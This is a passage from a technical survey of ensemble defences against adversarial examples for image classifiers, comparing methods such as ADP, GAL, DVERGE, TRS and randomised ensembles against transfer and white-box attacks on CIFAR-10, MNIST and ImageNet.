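A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposed. A small step of length ε along $F$'s gradient raises $F$'s loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell_F\|$ and $G$'s by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell_G\|\,S$, so the cosine $S$ is roughly the fraction of the increase in $G$'s loss that a step of the same length along $G$'s own gradient would cause.

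Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, expect the gradients of separately trained networks to be roughly at right angles. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. If two networks' gradients had a cosine of 0.1, they would be close to a right angle, but a step along one would still affect the other network about five times as much as a step in a random direction. The gradient at the original image also describes only the first step of an iterated attack.

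### How attackers improve transfer

An iterated attack tends to fit its perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate that the target does not share. Momentum reduces this by accumulating gradients over the steps:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

The factor μ sets how much of the past gradients to keep. Gradient components that change sign from step to step cancel in the sum, while those that persist build up. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, momentum raised the success rate of iterated FGSM by about 21 percentage points on VGG-16, to 57.9%, and nearly doubled it on the vision transformer, to 14.5%.

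An attacker can also compute one perturbation on several surrogates, usually by averaging their losses or outputs. A perturbation that fools all of them must exploit something they have in common, which an unseen target may well share.

Flat maxima help for a related reason. The target's loss surface is similar but not identical to the surrogate's, so a perturbation on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the target's peak, which is less of a problem on a broad plateau. RAP searches for a perturbation whose loss stays high even when a second perturbation is chosen to lower it. Variance tuning replaces the gradient at the current point with roughly the average gradient around it. Combined with momentum, it reached 70.8% on VGG-16 and 31.9% on the vision transformer.

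The Common Weakness attack, which Chen, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, combines flatness with several surrogates. Near surrogate $i$'s own best adversarial point $p_i$, the gap between the loss at $x$ and the loss at $p_i$ is approximately

$$\tfrac12 (x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i),$$

where $H_i$ describes the curvature. The gap is small for every surrogate if the curvature is low and if $x$ lies close to all the points $p_i$. The attack therefore searches for flat regions and also for regions where the surrogates' best points lie close together. It pursues the second aim by favouring steps on which the surrogates' gradients have a high cosine. This is the reverse of what several of the defences do to their own members.

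### Two early penalties: ADP and GAL

ADP, short for adaptive diversity promoting, comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, by Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019). Training rewards the quantity

$$a\,H\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_i f_i(x)\Big) + b\,\log V^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights. The entropy $H$ is higher when the averaged prediction is less certain. To get $V$, take each member's scores for the wrong classes only, rescale them to length one and compute the volume that these vectors span. For two members, $V^2$ is one minus the squared cosine between the two vectors. Suppose the image shows a cat. If one member gives most of its remaining probability to "dog" and the other to "frog", $V^2$ is close to 1, and if both prefer "dog" it is close to 0.

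ADP rewards members for scoring the incorrect classes differently on the training image, but it does not constrain how those scores change when the pixels change. Members can therefore disagree completely about the second-best class and still all fail under the same perturbation. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, 60% to 70% of the perturbations computed on one ADP member also fooled another.

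GAL, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* by Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), works on the gradients instead. It penalises

$$\log \sum_{i<j} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x \ell_i, \nabla_x \ell_j)\big),$$

in which the exponential gives the most closely aligned pairs the most weight. Training thus pushes the members' gradients apart.

For two members, the penalty is lowest at a cosine of −1. The two-member ensemble with slopes of +5 and −5 has that cosine, yet both members were wrong at $x_2 = 0.1$ because of their curvature. The same thing can happen in trained networks. In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a penalty only on the size of the cosine. The ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.02 but 0% under PGD with ε = 0.01.

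Adam and Speciel raise a geometric objection to penalizing pairwise cosines. The squared length of a sum of $n$ unit vectors cannot be negative, so the average cosine between them cannot be below $-1/(n-1)$. That limit is −1 for two members, −0.5 for three and about −0.14 for eight. With many members, the penalty therefore favors angles close to 90 degrees, which they expect between separately trained networks anyway.

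Adam and Speciel propose measuring the share of all directions that lower every member's confidence in the correct class. This share is 1/2 for identical members, about 1/4 for two members with gradients at right angles, and 1/8 for three with gradients all at right angles. It is zero for three gradients in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. The measure assumes that the members are roughly linear. Adam and Speciel also warn against treating it as a measure of robustness. Three copies of one adversarially trained network score 1/2, the worst possible value, but may still be more robust than three ordinary networks that score 1/8.

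### DVERGE: different fragile features

DVERGE tries to give each member different non-robust features. Take an image $x$ of a truck and another, $x_s$, of a cat. For member $j$, the procedure alters the cat within a training budget until one of the member's hidden layers responds to it as it does to the truck:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|h_j(z) - h_j(x)\|_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}.$$

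The result still looks like a cat but contains the fragile patterns that member $j$ associates with trucks. Every other member $i$ then trains to call it a cat, by minimising

$$\sum_{j\ne i} L\big(f_i(x'_j),\, y_s\big).$$

Member $i$ can no longer rely on the truck patterns that member $j$ uses. It can still use other fragile patterns, which is how DVERGE keeps most of the accuracy that adversarial training loses. The members are trained in turn, so the perturbations change as the networks do, whereas ensemble adversarial training trains only one network.

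In three-member ensembles tested with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), only 3% to 6% of successful perturbations transferred from one DVERGE member to another, compared with more than 80% between two of GAL's three members.

### TRS: misaligned gradients and smoothness

TRS, for transferability reduced smooth, adds a penalty for each pair of members:

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos(\nabla_x\ell_F, \nabla_x\ell_G)| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty\le\delta}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_F\|_2 + \|\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_G\|_2\Big).$$

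The first part is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. Yang, Li and colleagues use the absolute value because they worry that opposed gradients would make the members contradict each other. The second part penalises the slope of the loss at the steepest point found near the training image. Small slopes throughout a neighbourhood tend to go with low curvature, which would take a lot of computation to penalise directly.

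A pair of theorems motivates the penalty. Suppose that $F$ and $G$ both classify $x$ correctly and that an attacker wants both to predict the same wrong class. With an $L_2$ budget of ε, the probability that the attack succeeds on both is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}\Big) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

The terms are:

- $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$, the models' average losses on unaltered inputs. Accurate models have small ones.
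- $\ell_{\min}$, the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's class on an unaltered input. It is high if the models firmly reject that class.
- $B$, the greatest length of either model's gradient.
- $\bar S$, the highest cosine between the two gradients at any input.
- $\beta$, a limit on how fast either gradient changes per unit of distance. A linear loss has $\beta = 0$.

The square root comes from the angle θ between the two models' gradients. Any perturbation is at an angle of at least θ/2 to one of them, so at most a fraction $\cos(\theta/2)$ of its length lies along that gradient. This fraction is 1 for parallel gradients, 0.71 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. The term $\beta\varepsilon^2$ allows for curvature. If the denominator is zero or negative, the theorem gives no bound.

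The cosine affects the bound less than the emphasis on diversity suggests, since going from parallel to perpendicular gradients reduces the bracket only from 2 to 1.71. The theorem also holds when $G$ is $F$ itself, with $\bar S = 1, and it then limits direct attacks on a single model. Small gradients and low curvature therefore lower the bound mainly by making each member harder to fool.

The experiments also suggest that most of the robustness comes from smoothness, as *TRS* concludes. Under PGD with ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.0% for an ensemble trained with the similarity penalty alone, 13.8% with the smoothness penalty alone, and 15.1% with both. On MNIST with ε = 0.15, the corresponding figures were 0.0%, 80.7% and 85.1%.

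The other theorem gives a lower bound on the same probability. Let $q$ be the largest share of inputs on which the attack fails against the surrogate $F$, and let $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ be the models' ordinary error rates. Then the probability is at least

$$(1-q) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+q)+c_F(1-q)}{c_G+\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-q)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2\underline S}.$$

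Here $\underline S$ is the lowest cosine between the two gradients at any input, and the square root is the distance between them after rescaling both to length one. This distance is zero when the gradients point in the same direction, so closer alignment raises the guaranteed amount of transfer. The constants $c_F$ and $c_G$ are based on the ratio of the change in loss needed for the attacker's class to win to the length of the gradient. $c_F$ is the highest such ratio for the surrogate, and $c_G$ is the lowest for the target.

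This bound shows the direction of the dependence but is seldom informative. If $F$ and $G$ are the same network, every successful perturbation transfers, but the bound is zero or less because $c_F$ cannot be smaller than $c_G$, which makes the first fraction at least 1. The bound can be positive only if the surrogate is harder to fool on its easiest input than the target is on its hardest.

### Transfer from outside the ensemble

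Both theorems concern a pair of models, and training controls only the pairs inside the ensemble. How well a perturbation transfers from an outside surrogate $H$ to a member $G$ depends on the cosine between their gradients. Making the gradients of $G$ and another member $F$ less aligned doesn't determine that cosine. If the gradients of $F$ and $G$ are at right angles, $H$'s gradient can lie halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, and a step along it raises the loss of both.

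The proof of the upper bound does not depend on how the attacker found the perturbation, so the bound also limits how often a perturbation from outside the ensemble fools both $F$ and $G$. But an ensemble that averages scores can be wrong when only one member is fooled, if that member is confident enough. The bound's constants are also impractical to compute for a trained network because they are extremes over all possible inputs. In addition, the theorem uses an $L_2$ budget, while the tests use $L_\infty$.

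Transfer between members and transfer from outside can move in opposite directions. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues raised the training budget of a five-member DVERGE ensemble from 0.05 to 0.07, accuracy under outside transfer at ε = 0.03 rose from 57.2% to 66.5%. But in the ensemble trained with the larger budget, 79% of the perturbations computed on the second member fooled the fourth. Accuracy under white-box PGD at ε = 0.01 also fell, from 48.9% to 42.3%.

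### The DVERGE experiments

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles of three, five and eight small ResNet-20 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each ensemble averaged its members' probabilities. The attacker's surrogates were three ordinary ensembles of ResNet-20s, with three, five and eight members, so they closely resembled the targets.

The researchers made 30 adversarial versions of each image, using five attack runs for each combination of the three surrogates and two losses. Three of the runs were PGD with momentum from random starts. The fourth randomly resized and padded the image at every step, and the fifth gave more weight to gradients flowing through the network's skip connections. An image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 versions correctly. The white-box attack was 50-step PGD on the ensemble itself, with five random starts.

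The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.03. In the "same defence" column, the attacker trained the surrogates with the same method as the target.

| Ensemble, members | Unaltered | Transfer, ordinary surrogates | Transfer, same defence | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 | 93.9% | 0% | – | 0% |
| ADP, 3 | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| GAL, 3 | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| GAL, 8 | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
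| DVERGE, 3 | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, 3 | 77.2% | 73.2% | – | 48.2% |
| Adversarial training, 8 | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training, 8 | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

A three-member DVERGE ensemble classified about half the images correctly after 30 transfer attempts on each, but PGD applied directly to the ensemble reduced its accuracy to 2.2%. When the attacker knew the training method but not the weights, accuracy under transfer attacks fell by more than half, so the protection depends partly on the attacker not knowing how the ensemble was trained.

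Adding members helped DVERGE but hurt GAL. Adam and Speciel's geometric objection would predict this, since the GAL penalty can require less of each pair as the ensemble grows, but the comparison doesn't prove that this is the cause.

Adversarial training without any diversity term did better at this budget than ADP, GAL or DVERGE under both kinds of attack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 14 points. For small perturbations, this loss outweighs the gain in robustness. At ε = 0.01, the three-member DVERGE ensemble kept 83.2% accuracy under transfer attacks, compared with 76.3% for the adversarially trained ensemble. Training three members with DVERGE took 10.5 hours, only slightly less than the 11.5 hours for adversarial training, while ordinary training took one hour.

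### How the evidence for ADP fell apart

The three-member ADP ensemble had zero accuracy at ε = 0.03 under both attacks. Pang, Xu and colleagues had reported much better results in 2019. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined ADP and other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They found that the earlier tests had stopped PGD too soon, and that ADP fails once the attack runs for enough steps to converge.

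*TRS* reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at ε = 0.01 as the number of steps increases. The ADP ensemble's accuracy fell from 9.0% after 50 steps to 3.5% after 500 and 2.9% after 1,000. Over the same range, the TRS ensemble's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 50.2%.

ADP also shows a sign of gradient masking. At ε = 0.02, the eight-member ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under white-box PGD but 0.4% under transfer from ordinary surrogates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker with less knowledge did better. ADP ensembles also make poor surrogates, so an attacker who copied the defence would have weakened the attack. At ε = 0.01, the three-member target kept 34.7% accuracy against perturbations computed on other ADP ensembles and 20.9% against those from ordinary ensembles.

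### The TRS experiments

Yang, Li and colleagues followed the DVERGE set-up, with three ResNet-20 members and the same three kinds of ordinary surrogate ensemble. They made 18 attempts per image instead of 30, running PGD from three random starts on each of three surrogates with each of two losses. Their paper defines the resulting accuracy in two inconsistent ways. However, they measured 49.8% for DVERGE at ε = 0.03, close to the 51.0% in the original paper, which suggests that they too counted an image as correct only if every attempt failed.

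| Data, budget | Ensemble | Unaltered | Transfer | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | ADP | 91.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | GAL | 88.3% | 58.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | DVERGE | 91.9% | 69.0% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | TRS | 86.7% | 76.1% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| MNIST, 0.15 | ADP | 99.4% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| MNIST, 0.15 | GAL | 98.7% | 77.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
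| MNIST, 0.15 | DVERGE | 98.7% | 97.4% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| MNIST, 0.15 | TRS | 98.6% | 96.7% | 85.1% | 83.5% |

On MNIST, DVERGE and TRS have nearly the same accuracy under transfer attacks, but their accuracies under PGD differ by almost 60 points. On CIFAR-10, TRS led under both attacks at this budget, but its white-box accuracy was still low. The adversarially trained three-member ensemble in the DVERGE experiments kept 74.8% accuracy under transfer attacks at the same ε and 59.2% under PGD. Its transfer robustness was about the same as TRS's and its white-box robustness about four times as high, although its accuracy on unaltered images was only 77.2%.

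The number of attack attempts also matters. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, DVERGE kept between 32.4% and 38.3% accuracy under each of three strong transfer attacks run from a single surrogate ensemble, but 14.4% when all 18 attempts were counted together. TRS kept between 45.1% and 50.0% under the single attacks and 45.5% under the 18 attempts. The images that DVERGE misclassified seem to have varied more between attempts than those that TRS misclassified.

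TRS took about 3.7 times as long per training epoch as DVERGE on CIFAR-10. Neither paper reports a query attack, so their only evidence about black-box robustness comes from transfer attacks.

### Why transfer robustness can sit beside white-box weakness

A simple linear model reproduces the gap. Suppose three members have equally long gradients at right angles to each other, and each member alone fails after a perturbation of length 0.5 along its gradient. If the ensemble averages their scores, its gradient is shorter than a single member's by a factor of $\sqrt3$, so a white-box attacker needs a perturbation of length $0.5\sqrt3 \approx 0.87$. With eight such members, the attacker needs a length of 1.41.

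If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with each member's, a perturbation along the surrogate's gradient has only a tenth of the effect per unit of length, so the attacker needs a length of 5. In this example, the difference between the surrogate and the members increases the length needed for a transfer attack by a factor of ten, while diversity among the members increases the length needed for a white-box attack by at most a factor of $\sqrt n$, as long as no two members' gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

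In the DVERGE tests, going from three members to eight raised white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 from 37.4% to 56.5%, but the ensemble was still far from robust at larger perturbation budgets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues say that DVERGE spreads out the members' vulnerabilities without removing them. Each member still relies on fragile features, and an attacker with the weights can compute one perturbation that fools several members at once.

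Unlike ADP and the earlier cases, DVERGE does not appear to mask its gradients. White-box PGD lowers its accuracy more than transfer attacks do, as expected, and further steps lower it only slightly more. By following the gradients, PGD finds errors close to most images. Transfer attacks miss these errors because the surrogate's gradients point in the wrong direction. A better surrogate, or a search that queries the target, might find them.

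### Newer attacks and newer defences

The DVERGE and TRS papers used transfer attacks from 2020 or earlier, and later attacks have improved more against some defences than others. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM with momentum fooled an ImageNet classifier behind a denoising filter 17.9% of the time, while GRA, another gradient-based method, fooled it 73.6% of the time. Against an adversarially trained network, the same change of attack raised the rate only from 40.6% to 49.7%, and these rates include any images the network would have got wrong anyway. The benchmark does not include diversity-trained ensembles, and it is not yet known whether DVERGE and TRS would hold up like the adversarially trained network or fail like the denoiser. TRS seems more likely to hold up than DVERGE because its members are smoother.

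Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, address the white-box weakness more directly. Their method, iGAT, computes adversarial examples against the whole ensemble, divides them among the members by a probabilistic rule, and adds a term that penalises the members' worst errors. Deng and Mu add iGAT to existing ensemble defences and report improvements of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under white-box and black-box attacks. They also prove that, under assumptions about the members, an ensemble can have a lower average error on difficult examples than a single model, though this does not certify robustness for any particular input.

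*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, October 2026) measures how many different perturbations an attacker needs to fool most of a group of models. It defines the systemic robustness of a pool of $M$ models as $k^*/M$, where $k^*$ is the smallest number of perturbed versions of an input that together fool a chosen share of the pool. With 20 models and a target of 85%, the attacker has to fool 17. If one perturbation fools all 17, the value is 0.05, and if each model needs its own, it is 0.85. A value of 1 means that no set of perturbations within the budget reaches the target.

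The researchers built three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. In the first, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. In the second, they also differed in training data, augmentation and regularisation. The third added different architectures, with 16 convolutional networks and four simple ones. The researchers attacked all the models at once with PGD, set aside those it fooled, and continued the attack on the rest. These are joint white-box attacks, so the study measures the vulnerabilities the models share, not transfer from an outside surrogate.

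Systemic robustness rose with the diversity of the pool, and the pool with mixed architectures scored much higher than the others at ε = 0.05. Part of that gap may come from the convolutional networks being harder to fool individually, because the measure jumps to 1 whenever too few models can be fooled. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they trained 20 varied networks further on digits labelled by a single ResNet-18. The number of perturbations needed to fool 85% of the networks fell substantially, while the success rate against individual networks hardly changed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten small language models trained on the outputs of one larger model, where systemic robustness fell by 15.0% and individual robustness by 5.3%.

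For an ensemble, this means that members with different architectures can still share vulnerabilities if their labels come from the same source. Testing each member separately would not reveal that the vulnerabilities are shared. The study used pools of ordinarily trained classifiers, so it does not show how ADP, GAL, DVERGE or TRS would score. But its measure would suit them, because it directly counts what those four penalties are meant to increase indirectly.

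## Ensembles that randomise their answers

DVERGE and TRS always return the same answer for the same image, so an attacker has a fixed target to study. Other defences make their answers partly random. Some pick one member of the ensemble at random for each input and return its prediction. Others add random noise to the input or the scores, which makes a single network behave like an ensemble of noisy copies of itself.

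Each gradient reflects only one random draw, but an attacker who has the weights can average over the draws. If the ensemble picks at random among a few members, the attacker can compute this average exactly. When the randomness comes from noise, the attacker can estimate it by averaging the gradients of many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, used EoT against an adversarially trained Bayesian network and reduced its accuracy under PGD from 37.6% to 30.3%, about what ordinary adversarial training achieved.

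Against a transfer attack, chance helps only if the finished perturbation fails against some members, or if noise is enough to spoil it.

Randomisation hinders query attacks more than transfer attacks because query attacks compare answers. Square Attack, for example, can keep a useless change because of which member happened to answer. But an attacker can also resubmit the same image. If one of five members is picked at random to answer each time, a perturbation that fools two of them has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer on one submission and a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in five submissions.

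### The game-theoretic case for a random member

Suppose a defender has two classifiers, and for a certain image, perturbation *a* fools only the first and perturbation *b* only the second. If the defender always uses the same classifier, an attacker who knows which one it is succeeds every time, but if the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, either perturbation succeeds only half the time.

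In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot and colleagues generalised this idea to a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks an attack. In a pure Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its choice. The example has no such equilibrium, because the defender would answer *a* by switching to the second classifier and the attacker would then switch to *b*. The paper showed that for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that does better against deterministic attacks. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues let both sides randomise and proved that approximate equilibria then always exist.

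These results show that a good mixture exists, but a particular mixture may still be bad. Pinot and colleagues built theirs by boosted adversarial training (BAT), which gives the first network ordinary adversarial training and then trains the second on perturbations computed against the first. Picking one of the two at random gave about 15 percentage points more robust accuracy under PGD than using a single adversarially trained network.

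### Why PGD on the expected loss fails

The PGD attack in those tests already took the randomness into account. It maximised the expected loss, while robust accuracy depends on how many members are wrong, weighted by the probability $\alpha_i$ of drawing each:

$$\text{attacked:}\quad \sum_i \alpha_i\, L(f_i(x+\delta), y) \qquad\qquad \text{wanted:}\quad \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{1}[f_i(x+\delta)\neq y].$$

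In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that PGD can overestimate the robustness of a randomised ensemble even when its members are linear. The gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, so PGD in effect attacks an average classifier that the ensemble never uses. For example, two members might have gradients at right angles, with each failing after a perturbation of length 0.8ε along its own gradient. PGD moves along the diagonal between the gradients, where a step of length ε goes only 0.71ε towards each boundary and fools neither member. A step of the same length along either gradient would fool one member and halve the accuracy.

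The expected loss can also be higher for a perturbation that makes one member extremely confident in a wrong class than for one that narrowly fools several members. Consistent with this, PGD with ten random restarts, which keeps the result with the highest expected loss, left one ensemble with slightly higher accuracy (62.95%) than PGD without random starts did (61.10%).

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, deals with the members one at a time:

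1. Order the members by their probability of being drawn, starting with the most likely.
2. Approximate the current member as linear around the current point and find its nearest decision boundary.
3. Add a push towards that boundary, large enough to fool this member if the boundary is within one step's reach, and rescale the combined step.
4. Keep the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.
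5. Go on to the next member, and repeat the whole pass for a fixed number of steps while staying within the budget.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that when the members are linear two-class classifiers that all classify the original input correctly, ARC finds a successful perturbation if one exists. PGD on the expected loss has no such guarantee. For neural networks, the evidence for ARC is experimental. The table gives robust accuracy for BAT ensembles of two networks, with a budget of 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet).

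| Data and architecture | One network, PGD | Random draw, PGD | Random draw, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

In every row, the gain over a single network becomes a loss. The ensembles drew the first network about 90% of the time. If an attacker could fool the second ResNet-20 on every CIFAR-10 image, and both networks at once wherever PGD fools the first, accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.66%, or about 41.1%. The ensemble's accuracy under ARC was close to that, at 40.71%, so the second network seems to have contributed almost nothing. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of drawing each network, the ensemble did best under ARC when it always used the first.

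Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, later worked out when drawing between two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each one. Let $q$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either, but not both with the same perturbation. Randomising beats the better classifier if and only if

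$$q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|.$$

The best choice is then a fair coin, and the attacker's success rate is $(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)/2$. BAT's second network has $\eta_2 = 1$, because it learns to resist only the first network's perturbations. For the ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10, $\eta_1$ is about 0.54, so $q$ would have to exceed 0.46 for a fair coin to be the best choice. On at least 84% of the images where the first network can be fooled, there would have to be no single perturbation that fools both networks. This is very unlikely, because perturbations tend to transfer.

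DVERGE members look better suited to a random draw, since they are about equally robust and rarely fail under each other's perturbations. When one of three members was drawn with equal probability, accuracy at 8/255 was 43.36% under PGD on the expected loss but 14.88% under ARC. Fooling only one member per input would have left accuracy at 67%, so ARC must have fooled more than two of the three on average.

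Dbouk and Shanbhag have since proposed BARRE, which uses boosting to train members that are then drawn at random. They report that it matches the robustness of adversarial training and of a strong deterministic ensemble with a fraction of the computation. It does use less computation, because only one member runs per input, but this is a smaller benefit than BAT seemed to offer.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

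*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) uses noise instead of a random draw, and builds its ensemble mostly from a single network. The defence turns each CIFAR image into four copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour, and gives the network all four copies at once.

The members are simple linear classifiers attached to the network's successive layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that a perturbation computed to fool the last layer barely affects predictions from earlier layers. To combine the layers they devised a rule called CrossMax:

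1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit, so that its preferred class scores zero.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. For each class, return the third-highest of the resulting scores.

The rule is meant to stop one overconfident member from deciding the outcome. The member that supplies the third-highest score also changes as the attacker alters the image, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan count as an advantage. The function that a gradient attack optimises therefore keeps switching.

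The evaluation used the version of AutoAttack for classifiers with random components, which consists of two gradient attacks and leaves out Square Attack. At 8/255, a combination of three self-ensembles kept 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, it kept 78.13% and 51.28%. The best published models at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation also produced images that people could recognise as the target class. Robust networks were already known to have this property, which made the result more believable.

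Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found signs of gradient masking. Their plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes. Fixing the defence's random choices made the loss surface much smoother, and averaging over many draws revealed its large-scale shape.

The other sign came from testing the attack on a modified defence, with the last layer retrained so that every input was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack, run as in the original evaluation, succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

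Their own attack computes perturbations on a copy of the defended model that replaces CrossMax with a plain average, then transfers them to the original model. They trained the models with the defence's public code. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images as they added each technique to PGD.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
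| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a similar attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, transfer accounted for the largest single drop in accuracy. Accuracy also fell when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax and attacked the copy directly, but that could have meant that CrossMax provided real robustness. The transferred perturbations ruled this out, because they fooled the model with CrossMax in place. The attacker still needs the weights to make the copy, so this is a white-box use of transfer and doesn't show how well the defence would resist attacks from an independently trained surrogate.

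These figures come from a corrected version. The first version reported accuracy near zero, but its attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the perturbations could therefore reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug and now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

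Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model under correctly bounded attacks, which is somewhat better than 13.6% but less than half of the original 48%. He adds that some successful perturbations changed what people saw. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. These examples show that a perturbation of 8/255 can visibly change a small picture, but two images are weak evidence for a general claim, and Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes in only some of their perturbations.

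### Secret labels and a proof against transfer

An ensemble can also make its random choices once, during training, and keep them secret. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, train $M$ binary classifiers. For each network, they assign every class to one of two groups by coin toss, then train the network to tell the groups apart. One network might separate cats, trucks and frogs from all the other classes.

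Each class has a codeword of $M$ bits that records its group in every network. To classify an image, the ensemble collects the $M$ answers and finds the nearest codeword. If the answers differ from it in less than a fraction $r$ of the bits, the ensemble returns that codeword's class. Otherwise it gives no answer. The codewords of two classes differ in about half their bits, so an attacker has to change many answers in the right pattern without knowing the groups.

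The proof rests on an assumption about a single network. Fix any perturbation in advance, and consider only groupings that separate the true class from the attacker's target class. The perturbation must then fail to change the network's answer with some probability $\delta$ that does not become negligible as the number of classes grows. If $r < \delta/2$, the chance of pushing the ensemble into a given wrong class is at most

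$$\exp\!\big(-2M(\delta/2 - r)^2\big).$$

With 100 networks, $\delta = 0.4$ and $r = 0.05$, this is about 1%. With $\delta = 0.1$, the condition fails and the bound doesn't guarantee any protection.

Shi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with 40 such networks, using perturbations of 8 levels generated from an ordinary ten-class network. It held for most pairs of classes, but many images were vulnerable when the target class was frog. They suggest that the networks learn to detect frogs whichever group frogs are assigned to. The test used only two standard attacks, although the assumption covers every allowed perturbation. The training data and method are public, so a harder test would be to train networks on random groupings, as an attacker could, and search for a perturbation that changes most of their answers.

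The theorem allows queries as long as the attacker chooses them all before seeing any answer. One network's vote affects the ensemble's answer only when the number of differing bits is at the threshold. Queries chosen in advance rarely meet this condition, so the attacker learns almost nothing about any one network.

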